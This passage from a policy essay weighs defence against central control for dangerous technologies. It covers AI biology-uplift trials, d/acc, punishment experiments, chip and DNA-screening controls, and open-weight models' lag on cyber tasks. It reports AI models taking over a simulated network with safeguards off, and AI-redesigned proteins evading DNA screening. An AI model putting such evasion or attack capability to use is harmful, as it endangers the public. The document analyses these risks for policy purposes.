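This is the best public evidence on the question, but it doesn't show that AI gives no help. The data are compatible with a wide range of effects, partly because so few people finished. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on testing whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, points out that high failure rates in both groups made it harder for the trial to detect a difference. If 5% of people completed a procedure without AI and 10% with it, a trial with 75 people in each group would miss the difference about four times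 out of five. The models tested are also more than a year old, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

Newer evidence is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also describes a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. This result differs from that of the laboratory trial, as one would expect if hands-on skill is the main remaining obstacle. But the review also reports that AI systems have planned and carried out physical experiments themselves, so laboratory robots may eventually make a novice's lack of hands-on skill less important.

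Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some using Beam and others using a rival model, Kimi K3. A rubric listed 14 things a workable plan should contain, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support that conclusion because, by Reflection's own account, it had few participants and one outlier. Comparing two AI models also can't show how much both of them help. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

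None of these studies measures what AI does for defenders. An experienced vaccine laboratory may gain little from basic advice but a great deal from faster design. It would still have to test and manufacture the vaccine.

### Buterin's programme

If the balance differs so much between technologies, a society could try to build the ones that favour defence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed this in a 2023 essay on technological optimism and developed the idea in *d/acc* (2025). The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that are more useful for protection than for destruction, without giving more power to a central authority.

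His examples come from several fields:

- Against disease, he favours air filtering, tests of waste water that reveal an outbreak early, cheap devices that detect viruses in the air, and vaccines whose recipes anyone can use.
- Against hacking, he favours mathematical proofs that a program does what it should, and software that confines a break-in to one part of a computer.
- Against manipulation, he cites Community Notes, a system in which users of a social network add corrections to misleading posts.
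- Against physical disruption, he cites solar panels and batteries, which let a household keep its power when the grid fails.

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. At first most people take no action and rely on filtered air and ventilation. As the outbreak goes on, about 60% put on a mask when a pocket device detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. Transmission falls below one new case per infected person, and the disease disappears within two months. The story is only an illustration, but its defences work even when many people make no effort, as a dispersed defence must.

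He rejects dispersal without this emphasis on defence because he thinks that where attack is easier, people face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering protection and then ruling them permanently. He also rejects central control, because the centre is often a source of danger itself. His examples from Covid include the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that the virus spread through the air, and government-funded research as a possible origin of the pandemic, though that origin remains disputed.

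Many of these defences are public goods, and Buterin acknowledges that their developers often can't make a living from them. He has worked on ways for large groups to fund such projects without a government choosing which ones get the money. He therefore accepts that dispersed defenders need an organised way to be paid, as the example of the 69 searchers suggests.

### The offence-dominance objection

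Some critics think no amount of defensive technology will be enough. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that advanced AI will make some extremely destructive weapons cheap, and that each year it will cost less to train an AI system that can design them. If even one such weapon has no good defence, spreading AI widely to strengthen defenders will eventually arm someone who uses it. Mutual deterrence doesn't solve this, because it breaks down as more actors have the weapon.

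The essay also argues that attackers have a cost advantage. Defenders have to prepare for every threat, while an attacker can focus on one they have neglected, or release two diseases at once to overwhelm a health system that could have handled either alone. A country that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on missile interceptors can still lose a city to a bomb in a shipping container. Success against ordinary diseases might not help against mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones), because existing drugs might not affect it.

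The essay concludes that a central authority has to get the most powerful AI first and use that lead to stop everyone else from acquiring such weapons. According to the essay, this authority would probably be the American and Chinese governments acting together. Once the authority had removed or restricted AI's dangerous abilities, ordinary people could still use it for medicine and other purposes.

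Part of this argument is hard to answer, because nobody can rule out a weapon that gets past every defence. This is the same problem as Bostrom's black ball. The essay's claim that spending on defence has to grow exponentially as threats multiply is weaker. The essay gives no model to support it, and some defences work against many threats at once. Clean air, for example, reduces the spread of many airborne diseases, so adding a second disease doesn't double the cost.

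Prevention is also a weakest-link task. If a weapon is cheap to make and one copy is enough for a catastrophe, the authority has to stop every laboratory, company and state that might build it. With 1,000 places to watch and an independent 99% chance of success at each, the authority has only a 0.004% chance of stopping them all. Its chances improve if it can use a choke point to reduce the number of places, but then the argument for central control depends on the choke point as well as on the weakness of defence.

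Buterin also objects to Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States should race to gain a decisive lead in AI and then force China to accept limits. He thinks this could combine the dangers of competition with those of central control, and that any limits should apply to everyone equally. But he accepts that defences may arrive too late, so he would support liability rules and, if necessary, a way to pause most of the world's large-scale computing.

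A commenter on the essay goes further and welcomes cheap offensive weapons. In his view, ordinary people gained political power when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and they will lose it if they can no longer threaten their rulers. He thinks a small group will be able to hurt a powerful state but never to defeat it. But a weapon that can hurt a state can usually hurt ordinary people too, and a contagious disease may hurt them more, since rulers are likely to get the vaccine first.

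### Developing the defence first

Whether defence can work may depend on which technology arrives first. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues proposed a principle of "differential technology development", which calls for delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Technologies that reduce risk include defences such as better vaccines, safety features for dangerous technologies, and less dangerous substitutes that provide the same benefit, such as solar power in place of coal.

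Suppose a new method of attack will become available in 2030 and a defence against it in 2035, and that there is a 5% chance of a catastrophic attack in each unprotected year. The chance of at least one such attack over the five years is 23%. Getting the defence three years earlier, or delaying the method of attack by three years, reduces this to 10%. Speeding up both by three years leaves it at 23%, so faster progress in general doesn't have the same effect.

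Speeding up a defence takes money and researchers, but it doesn't require denying anyone access to technology. Delaying a method of attack usually requires some central control, at least for a time. Supporters of dispersal can therefore accept the part of the principle about speeding up defences more easily than the part about delaying methods of attack. Buterin's programme mostly consists of speeding up defences. He doubts that attempts to slow technology down can last, because whoever breaks the rules gets ahead.

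Technologies that favour defenders can also be difficult to tell apart from those that favour attackers. Research into how a virus escapes immunity may lead to a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Air filters are an easier choice because they have no obvious use in an attack.

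## Punishment by peers and by a central authority in experiments

When no defence can stop an attack, people can still punish the attacker, either directly or through a central authority. Economists have compared the two arrangements in laboratory games where each player gains by acting against the group's interest.

### The public goods game

Four players each receive 20 tokens, which they can exchange for money at the end. Each decides how many to put into a common pot and keeps the rest. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four players, whatever each of them put in. A token in the pot is therefore worth 1.6 tokens to the group but returns only 0.4 to the player who contributed it.

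The table shows what one player earns if each of the other three contributes either everything or nothing.

| Others who contribute everything | She contributes everything | She keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 20 |
| One | 16 | 28 |
| Two | 24 | 36 |
| Three | 32 | 44 |

A player earns 12 more by keeping her tokens than by contributing them, whatever the others do. But her contribution would have given each of the other three players 8, or 24 in all, so the group as a whole earns 12 less when she keeps her tokens. If all four keep their tokens they earn 20 each, and if all four contribute they earn 32 each. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as in the example of the two householders and the watchman, but with four players.

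A free rider, who contributes little or nothing, withholds a benefit but doesn't attack anyone, so he is only a rough stand-in for a defector. The game becomes a closer test of dispersal when experimenters add a second stage in which players can pay to take tokens from one another. This power to punish is like a small weapon because its holder can use it on anyone, including people who have contributed everything. Experimenters can give it to all the players or to just one.

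### When every player can punish

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested Hobbes's doubts about unenforced promises with a related game about a shared resource, such as a fishery, that each user gains by overusing. Some groups could talk, some could fine one another, and some could talk once and then use fines, all without an outside enforcer. Fines alone did little good, because the players lost much of what they gained to the cost of fining and being fined. Talking helped even without fines, and groups that talked and then chose to adopt fines did very well.

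In those experiments the same people played together for an unknown number of rounds and could build reputations, so a selfish player might have punished others in order to gain later. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) removed most of that motive. Their 112 students played the game above for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some stayed in the same group of four, while others changed groups at random every round. After seeing what each member had contributed, a player could give any of them up to ten points, each of which cut that person's earnings for the round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token and ten points cost 30.

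The second stage made a large difference to average contributions. It would have made none if everyone had been purely selfish, because a selfish player who will probably never meet the others again has no reason to pay to punish them.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
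| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The further free riders fell below the group's average contribution, the more heavily other players punished them. In the changing groups, players who were punished for holding tokens back raised their contributions in the next round 78% of the time. Much of the effect came from the threat alone. When groups that had played without punishment started the rounds that allowed it, contributions jumped at once, before anyone had been punished. Fehr and Gächter think anger makes the threat believable. In a separate questionnaire, people imagined meeting a free rider after they and others had contributed generously, and they reported a median anger of 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

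In the first round with punishment, groups earned about 40% less than they did without it. Groups with fixed membership earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and groups with changing membership did so only from the ninth. By the last round, the gain was about 20% in the fixed groups and 10% in the changing ones. Dispersed punishment therefore protected cooperators well, but only after several rounds of lower earnings while people learned to take it seriously.

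### When peers punish the wrong people

Fehr and Gächter's players were students in Zurich. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each punishment point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. The table gives average contributions for seven of the cities.

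| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Some people punished others who had contributed as much as they had, or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. In some cities, it was about as harsh as the punishment of free riders. It occurred in every city, but it was rare in Boston and common in Muscat and Athens. Cities with more of it tended to have lower contributions (a rank correlation of −0.90). There was evidence that punishment raised contributions in only 11 of the 16 cities, and for some of those the evidence was weak.

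Revenge explains part of this antisocial punishment. Players did not know who had punished them, but they could guess it was the high contributors, and people who had just lost tokens to punishment spent more on it in the next round. Other players may have wanted to earn more than everyone else, or resented people whose generosity made them look bad.

Each punishment point destroys 4 tokens, 1 of the punisher's and 3 of the target's. A token contributed to the pot adds only 0.6 to the group's earnings, so a point has to raise contributions by nearly 7 tokens to make up for the tokens it destroys. Where punishment doesn't raise contributions, as in Athens, it only reduces the group's earnings.

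Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where surveys showed more tolerance of tax evasion and where the rule of law was weak. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that antisocial punishment gives modern societies another reason to leave punishment to the state. Their finding weakens the case for armed neighbours as a substitute for absent police, because peers punished most sensibly where the police and courts already worked. However, 16 groups of students are a small sample for comparing countries.

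In ordinary life, people often know who punished them and can retaliate. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) added a third stage in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to punish them back. When groups changed every round, contributions in the last round averaged 1.8 tokens without punishment and 3.1 when players could punish and retaliate. In a control session of twelve people who could punish but not retaliate, the average was 9.3.

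In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, free riding returned, and groups earned less than they would have without punishment. Similarly, a burglar who expects a resident to have a gun may bring one himself.

Retaliation against punishers doesn't always reduce cooperation. Nikiforakis reshuffled the players' labels each round, so nobody could build a reputation. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, players kept the same label throughout, and cooperation was no lower than in earlier experiments without retaliation. Groups that could communicate contributed and earned more, whether or not members could retaliate.

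The largest experiment of this kind suggests why earlier ones disagree. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay et al., 2025) varied 14 features of the game, including its length and whether players could communicate, and tested 360 combinations on 7,100 people. Peer punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a gain of 43% to a loss of 44%. The features also interact. For example, how much a longer game helps depends on whether players can communicate. An experiment in one setting is therefore a poor guide to whether peer punishment would leave people better off in another.

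### The second-order problem

Even when peers punish only free riders, the punisher has to pay. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each contribute 20 tokens and Dan keeps his. Dan earns 44 tokens and the others earn 24 each. At Herrmann's prices, each punishment point costs Ann 1 token and Dan 3. Four points would only cancel the 12 tokens Dan gained by keeping his own, so Ann buys 5 to make free riding unprofitable. The table shows what happens if this persuades Dan to contribute in the next round.

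| | This round | Next round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who punishes | 19 | 32 | 51 |
| Ben and Cara, who leave it to her | 24 | 32 | 56 |
| Dan | 29 | 32 | 61 |

If nobody had punished Dan and he had gone on keeping his tokens, Ann would have earned 48. Punishing him is worthwhile for her, but she would do better if Ben or Cara did it. If all three reason this way, nobody punishes Dan. If the four will never meet again, Ann only loses 5 tokens by punishing him. People who contribute but leave punishment to others therefore do better than those who punish, which is known as the second-order problem. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which more successful strategies spread and the cost of punishing puts punishers at the same disadvantage.

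Peers could punish Ben and Cara for doing nothing, but in experiments they rarely do. It is also hard to know whom to blame, because when everyone contributes, a person who would have punished a free rider looks the same as one who wouldn't.

In two experiments, groups tended to move towards central punishment without anyone imposing it. In Diekmann and Przepiorka's *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (2015), some players had a greater ability to punish than others. Groups tended to leave punishment to their strongest member without discussing it, even when that person lost by it. In Gross, Méder and colleagues' *Building the Leviathan* (2016), players could transfer their power to punish to someone else. Peer punishment failed to overcome free riding, but groups that could transfer the power kept cooperation going. Cooperators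 who did not want to punish anyone gave their power to players who did.

### Paying for a central punisher

A group can also pay for punishment in advance. In Yamagishi's *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986), members of four-person groups could contribute to a fund used to fine whoever had given least to the common project. People who trusted others least paid the most into the fund.

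Such a fund is itself a public good, so people may try to avoid paying for it. Sigmund and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, used a mathematical model to show why a fund can still survive. Everybody can see who has paid, even when there are no free riders to punish, so the fund can also fine people who contribute to the project but not to the fund. In the model, central punishment displaces peer punishment if the fund fines these people, but otherwise peer punishment does better. The drawback of a fund is that members pay for it every round, even when everyone behaves well, whereas peers pay only when they punish somebody.

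Central punishment can cost little if it follows a good rule. Andreoni and Gee (2012), in *Gun for hire*, let groups hire a mechanism that fined only the lowest contributor, by just enough that he would have earned more as the second lowest. If three players in the game above contribute 20 tokens and the fourth contributes 10, the fourth keeps 10 extra tokens but loses his 0.4 share of each, a gain of 6. A fine slightly above 6 leaves him worse off than if he had matched the others. Because nobody wants to be last, contributions rise until everyone gives 20 and nobody is fined. Groups paid for this mechanism more than 70% of the time, and it raised their earnings by 15% to 40%, mostly because players punished each other less.

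Andreoni and Gee's enforcer was a fixed rule that could not act from anger or self-interest, so this result doesn't show that centralisation itself makes punishment better. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (2016) compares central and peer punishment more directly, with the same cost and effect for both. The single authority never punished people who had contributed more than average, while peers sometimes did. Yet contributions were no higher under the authority, and free riders responded to both kinds of punishment in much the same way.

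### What players choose

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (2012) points out that commuters hardly ever attack fare-dodgers, because modern societies leave such offences to institutions. In the experiment, players could punish others themselves or pay into a fund that did it for them. Most chose the fund, provided that it also punished people who contributed to the group's project but did not pay for punishment.

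Hilbe and colleagues (2014), in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment*, offered players two communities. Both punished free riders, but only one also punished people who refused to pay for the punishment. Players who could move freely between the two tended towards the more lenient community. When they instead voted once, with the majority's decision binding everyone for the rest of the game, they preferred the stricter one. Moving alone to the strict community means giving up a chance to avoid paying, but players who vote for it know that everyone else will have to pay too.

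A vote can also improve punishment by peers. In Ertan, Page and Putterman's *Who to punish?* (2009), groups voted on whom their members could punish. No group ever allowed punishment of high contributors, and most eventually allowed punishment of low ones, which led to high contributions and earnings. The players still did the punishing, so the shared rule prevented antisocial punishment, the punishment of high contributors, without a central punisher. *Punishment: one tool, many uses* (2019), a research review, describes several experiments in which punishment promoted cooperation better when group members had to agree on it first.

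AI agents have also designed rules for such games. *Internal vs. External* (2026) simulated 30 deliberations in which groups of agents discussed their own rules. The agents often proposed penalties, always to be administered by an overseer or the system. They never proposed a rule that let one agent pay to punish another. This may reflect the text these systems learned from more than which arrangement works better.

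### When the central punisher takes bribes

Most of these experiments assume an honest authority. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2017), in *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire*, gave one player the power to punish the others and then let the others offer that player bribes. Suppose again that Dan gains 12 tokens by keeping his 20 while three others contribute. If he pays the punisher 5 to overlook it, he is still 7 ahead and the punisher has gained 5, while each contributor earns 24 instead of 32.

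Contributions were about 25% lower when bribes were possible. Giving the punisher more power raised contributions in the ordinary game but lowered them in the game with bribery. People who had grown up in more corrupt countries were more likely to accept bribes.

Two remedies, letting everyone see what the punisher did and making the punisher invest in the common project, could help. But when the punisher was weak and the project brought in little, they could reduce contributions further. A society that centralises punishment to avoid revenge and antisocial punishment therefore needs a way to keep the punisher honest, and making its conduct public may not be enough.

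### How far this applies to dangerous technologies

In these games, punishment comes after the act, each act does little harm, and every player is still there for the next round. Fehr and Gächter's groups could lose 40% of their earnings in the first round and recover. After a catastrophic attack, there may be nobody left to punish the attacker and no later round in which anyone could behave better.

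A rate of cooperation that works well in a public goods game may be far too low for a dangerous technology. With punishment available, 8% of Fehr and Gächter's players in changing groups still kept all their tokens in the last round. If such people are spread at random, 28% of groups of four contain at least one. A group with one free rider still earns well from the other three contributions, but if a single defector could destroy a society, everyone else's restraint would not protect it.

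A cooperator who is wrongly punished in Herrmann's experiment also loses only 3 tokens for each punishment point, and she can keep playing. If peers had to punish one another with the dangerous technology itself, a single act of revenge could do as much harm as the attacks they were trying to prevent.

Players in these experiments can see exactly what everyone contributed, and they care about losing tokens, whereas some attackers stay hidden or have nothing to lose. Giving the power to punish to a court instead of peers doesn't solve this, because the court also acts after the attack. Central control of a dangerous technology mostly has to work earlier, by keeping it away from people who would misuse it. None of these games tests that kind of control, because no one can take a player's tokens before he decides how to use them.

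## Whether restrictions reach the people they are aimed at

Opponents of gun bans use the slogan "if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns." They doubt that a central authority can keep weapons from people who would misuse them.

A restriction stops some share *r* of the defectors who would otherwise have the technology, and some share *c* of the cooperators. (The letters had other meanings in Wodarz and Komarova's model.) The slogan is true if *r* is close to 0 and *c* is close to 1. Both shares vary by technology, and a restriction can be worthwhile even when most defectors get around it.

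### When a leaky restriction helps

Suppose a town has 950 cooperators and 50 defectors. Each defector with a gun does 100 units of harm to cooperators a year. Each cooperator with a gun brings cooperators 2 units of benefit a year, after subtracting the harm from accidents. A restriction prevents *r* × 50 × 100 units of harm a year and sacrifices *c* × 950 × 2 units of benefit.

| Restriction | Defectors stopped | Cooperators stopped | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net gain to cooperators |
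|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban that defectors ignore | 5% | 95% | 250 | 1,805 | −1,555 |
| Weakly enforced ban | 30% | 95% | 1,500 | 1,805 | −305 |
| Better enforced ban | 50% | 95% | 2,500 | 1,805 | 695 |
| Background check | 20% | 5% | 1,000 | 95 | 905 |

A ban that disarms 95% of cooperators leaves them better off only if it also stops more than about 36% of defectors. The background check stops only 20% of defectors, but it does more good than a ban that stops half of them, because it disarms very few cooperators.

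With a more dangerous technology, a ban can be worthwhile even if the slogan is true. If each defector could do 10,000 worth of harm, the ban in the first row would prevent 25,000 of harm for the same loss of 1,805. Stopping one defector in 200 would be enough to justify it.

These sums treat all defectors alike. Suppose instead that 45 of the 50 are impulsive and do 50 units of harm each, while the other five are organised and do 550 each. The total is still 5,000. A ban that stops every impulsive defector and no organised one has an *r* of 90% but prevents only 45% of the harm. The people who get past a restriction are likely to be the most determined, so *r* can overstate how well it works.

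A restriction that stops only some attackers is also much less useful if many people could carry out an attack and a single success would destroy the town. If 100 defectors each have a 10% chance per year of succeeding, stopping half of them still leaves a 99.5% chance that the town is destroyed within a year, and stopping 90 leaves a 65% chance.

### What makes a restriction feasible

Even with guns, *r* need not be close to 0, since the interviews that Wodarz and Komarova used suggest that few offenders in England are armed. *r* is easier to raise when a technology depends on a choke point. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites four features that make computing power easy to govern: authorities can detect it, measure it and exclude particular users from it, and only a few companies supply it. Enriched uranium has much the same features.

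Restrictions are also less effective on things that can be copied for free. A control that fails one time in a thousand would let out only a little uranium, but it would fail completely for software, because anyone with a leaked program can pass on more copies.

| | Can authorities detect it? | Who can supply it? | Cost of another copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Usually, because production needs specialised plants | A few states and companies | High |
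| Encryption software | Hardly ever | Any capable programmer | Almost nothing |
| DNA made to order | When the supplier checks orders | Many companies | Low |
| Advanced AI chips | Large data centres are visible, single chips are not | A few companies | High |
| A downloaded AI model | Hardly ever | Anyone with a copy | Almost nothing |

### Uranium, encryption and DNA

About 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations use fuel enriched to between 3% and 5%, and a bomb typically uses uranium enriched to about 90%. A country can therefore have nuclear power without the material for a bomb, so a restriction can have a high *r* and a low *c*.

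The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 takes advantage of this. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear states promise to pursue disarmament. Exporting countries also coordinate their controls, track shipments and measure quantities before and after transit.

In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 having them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't account for the whole difference, because Kennedy was warning of a danger he wanted to prevent, and many countries had other reasons to go without a bomb, such as its cost or an American promise to protect them. The treaty also did least to stop the states that most wanted a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined,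 and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. They think the controls were at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to do without.

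Encryption software had no such bottleneck. In the 1990s the American government restricted its export, arguing that it would help criminals communicate secretly. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount, the government also proposed a backdoor for itself and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with the source code of an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

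The slogan fits this case well. Criminals abroad could download the software or write their own, while law-abiding foreign customers of American companies got deliberately weakened versions. As late as 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak encryption once meant for export. The controls may have kept some careless criminals from encrypting their messages, because few people then had strong encryption built into the products they used. But encryption mainly protects its users, so withholding it from law-abiding people harmed them.

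Screening DNA orders is more like the background check. Laboratories order DNA from companies, which can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Most customers order nothing on the list, so *c* is close to 0. Whether *r* is high depends on the companies that don't screen, because an attacker can order from one of them. If nine in ten companies screened perfectly, they would stop about 90% of attackers who picked a company at random, but very few of those who looked for a company that didn't screen.

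A 2024 American framework required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen their orders. It did not require companies to screen orders from anyone else. An executive order of May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace the framework. Screening has done badly in tests. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple disguises to order harmless fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them.

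Screening software can improve quickly. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that their genetic sequences escaped detection. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work, but updates don't help with companies that don't use the software.

### Chips as the uranium of AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Developers need huge numbers of these chips to train the most capable models, and few companies can make the chips. The paper reports a correlation of over 95% between the amount of computing used to train a model and its performance on standard tests.

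Hendrycks and colleagues propose that anyone selling high-end chips should need a licence that names the buyer, and that officials should visit data centres to check that the chips are still there. Chips could also report their own location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a message from a known landmark within that time, it can be at most 150 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip that turned up in the wrong country could switch itself off. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such measures would reduce smuggling but not end it.

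In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called chip smuggling "rampant". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has an interest in tighter controls. It also described a way around the controls called distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This takes much less computing than training from scratch, so it needs fewer chips. Anthropic thinks distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the best American ones, but not level with them.

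Falling costs weaken the choke point in another way. Kembery cites a projection that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability would fall about fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $25 million after one year and $100,000 after five. Better training methods would account for much of this. He cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given result halves every 8.4 months, a 140-fold reduction in five years. The estimate's uncertainty range is 5.3 to 13 months, so the five-year reduction could be anywhere from about 25-fold to 2,500-fold.

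Chip controls can keep a rival from training the most capable model at a given time, but they can't permanently keep a fixed level of ability out of reach. If training a model with some dangerous skill takes 10,000 chips today, a developer with a few hundred may be able to train an equally capable one within three years. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as fast.

Someone who only wants to use a model doesn't have to train it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that models that run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year. A small group can download one of these, so chip controls affect the group mainly by slowing the developers who would release such models.

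A badly chosen AI restriction can fit the slogan exactly. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic objected that this would do nothing about cyberattacks or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Under such a ban, *c* would be near 1 among those businesses and *r* would be near 0.

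### Nonproliferation or resilience

Hendrycks and colleagues propose different remedies for states and for small groups. They think rival states can deter one another from a dangerous bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what these groups can do. Besides controlling chips, this means protecting trained models from theft and getting AI companies to detect and block misuse.

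Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that governments should instead concentrate on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In their later essay they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single choke point. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the restriction would fail all at once, and a society that had relied on it would be unprepared.

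They also expect the restrictions to grow. Chip controls leave open-weight models available, so a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict those too. It might then need to license each new model and control what researchers publish. Each new digital technology could require another round of restrictions, whereas the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years. This is a prediction about politics, and a government could stop at chip controls, but it would then have to accept that the controls only delay the spread of dangerous abilities.

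Narayanan and Kapoor cite computer security as evidence that resilience works. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools because defenders funded them and had better access to the systems they were testing. Society adapted to them without restricting access, although for a painful period teenagers could bring down major websites.

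Recent AI systems somewhat weaken the comparison. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had two OpenAI models try to take over a well-protected simulated company network. Both succeeded in every completed run, devising new techniques as they went. The older search tools find flaws but don't plan and carry out a whole attack. In this test, however, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

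Resilience also depends on many people doing their part. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the poorly defended systems at real risk, and they admit that the American government is not good at the coordination required. An early test came in October 2026, when security teams faced a wave of critical vulnerabilities. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) noted that emergency responders were strained but thought this looked like the system working. He expected the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

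The two positions are closer on biology than their names suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials as forms of resilience, but both measures restrict access at a choke point. Their disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is partly about where to restrict access. Screening DNA orders works whether the attacker got his instructions from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague, and it leaves everyone else free to use the model. It does nothing against a cyberattack, which may need no physical materials beyond a computer.

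### What a few months are worth

Companies can monitor or withdraw a model that runs only on their own computers. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, those controls no longer stop a determined defector. The restriction's *r* then falls sharply, so the main benefit of the restriction is to delay defectors.

Researchers measure the delay by taking the best open-weight model and finding when a closed model first performed as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short computer-security tasks and on attacking several simulated networks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from February 2026 on the short tasks and matched one from November 2025 on the simulated networks. The table compares these results with other measurements, including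 the newest, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Measurement | What it covers | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released during most of 2025, so the gap appeared to be narrowing. Barry's higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because he used different tests and measured a newer model, GLM-5.3.

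Individual tests can give very different impressions. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) describes a July test on 41 Chrome flaws in which the leading American models gained full control in 20 cases and the open-weight Kimi K3 in none. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3, released in August, built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on the same benchmark, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that AISI had tested in April.

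Whether a few months are enough depends on the defence needed. If it takes longer than the lag, people are exposed for the difference. The table assumes that defenders start as soon as the closed model appears. The first two times come from *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), the third is an illustration, and the last is roughly how long Covid vaccination took.

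| Defensive task | Time needed | Exposure with a 4-month lag | Exposure with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a finished Firefox repair | 19 days (median) | None | None |
| Get an update to 90% of a group of managed Windows computers | 7 days | None | None |
| Repair a slow-moving business system | 6 months | 2 months | None |
| Develop a vaccine and give it to half the world | About 2 years | 20 months | 17 months |

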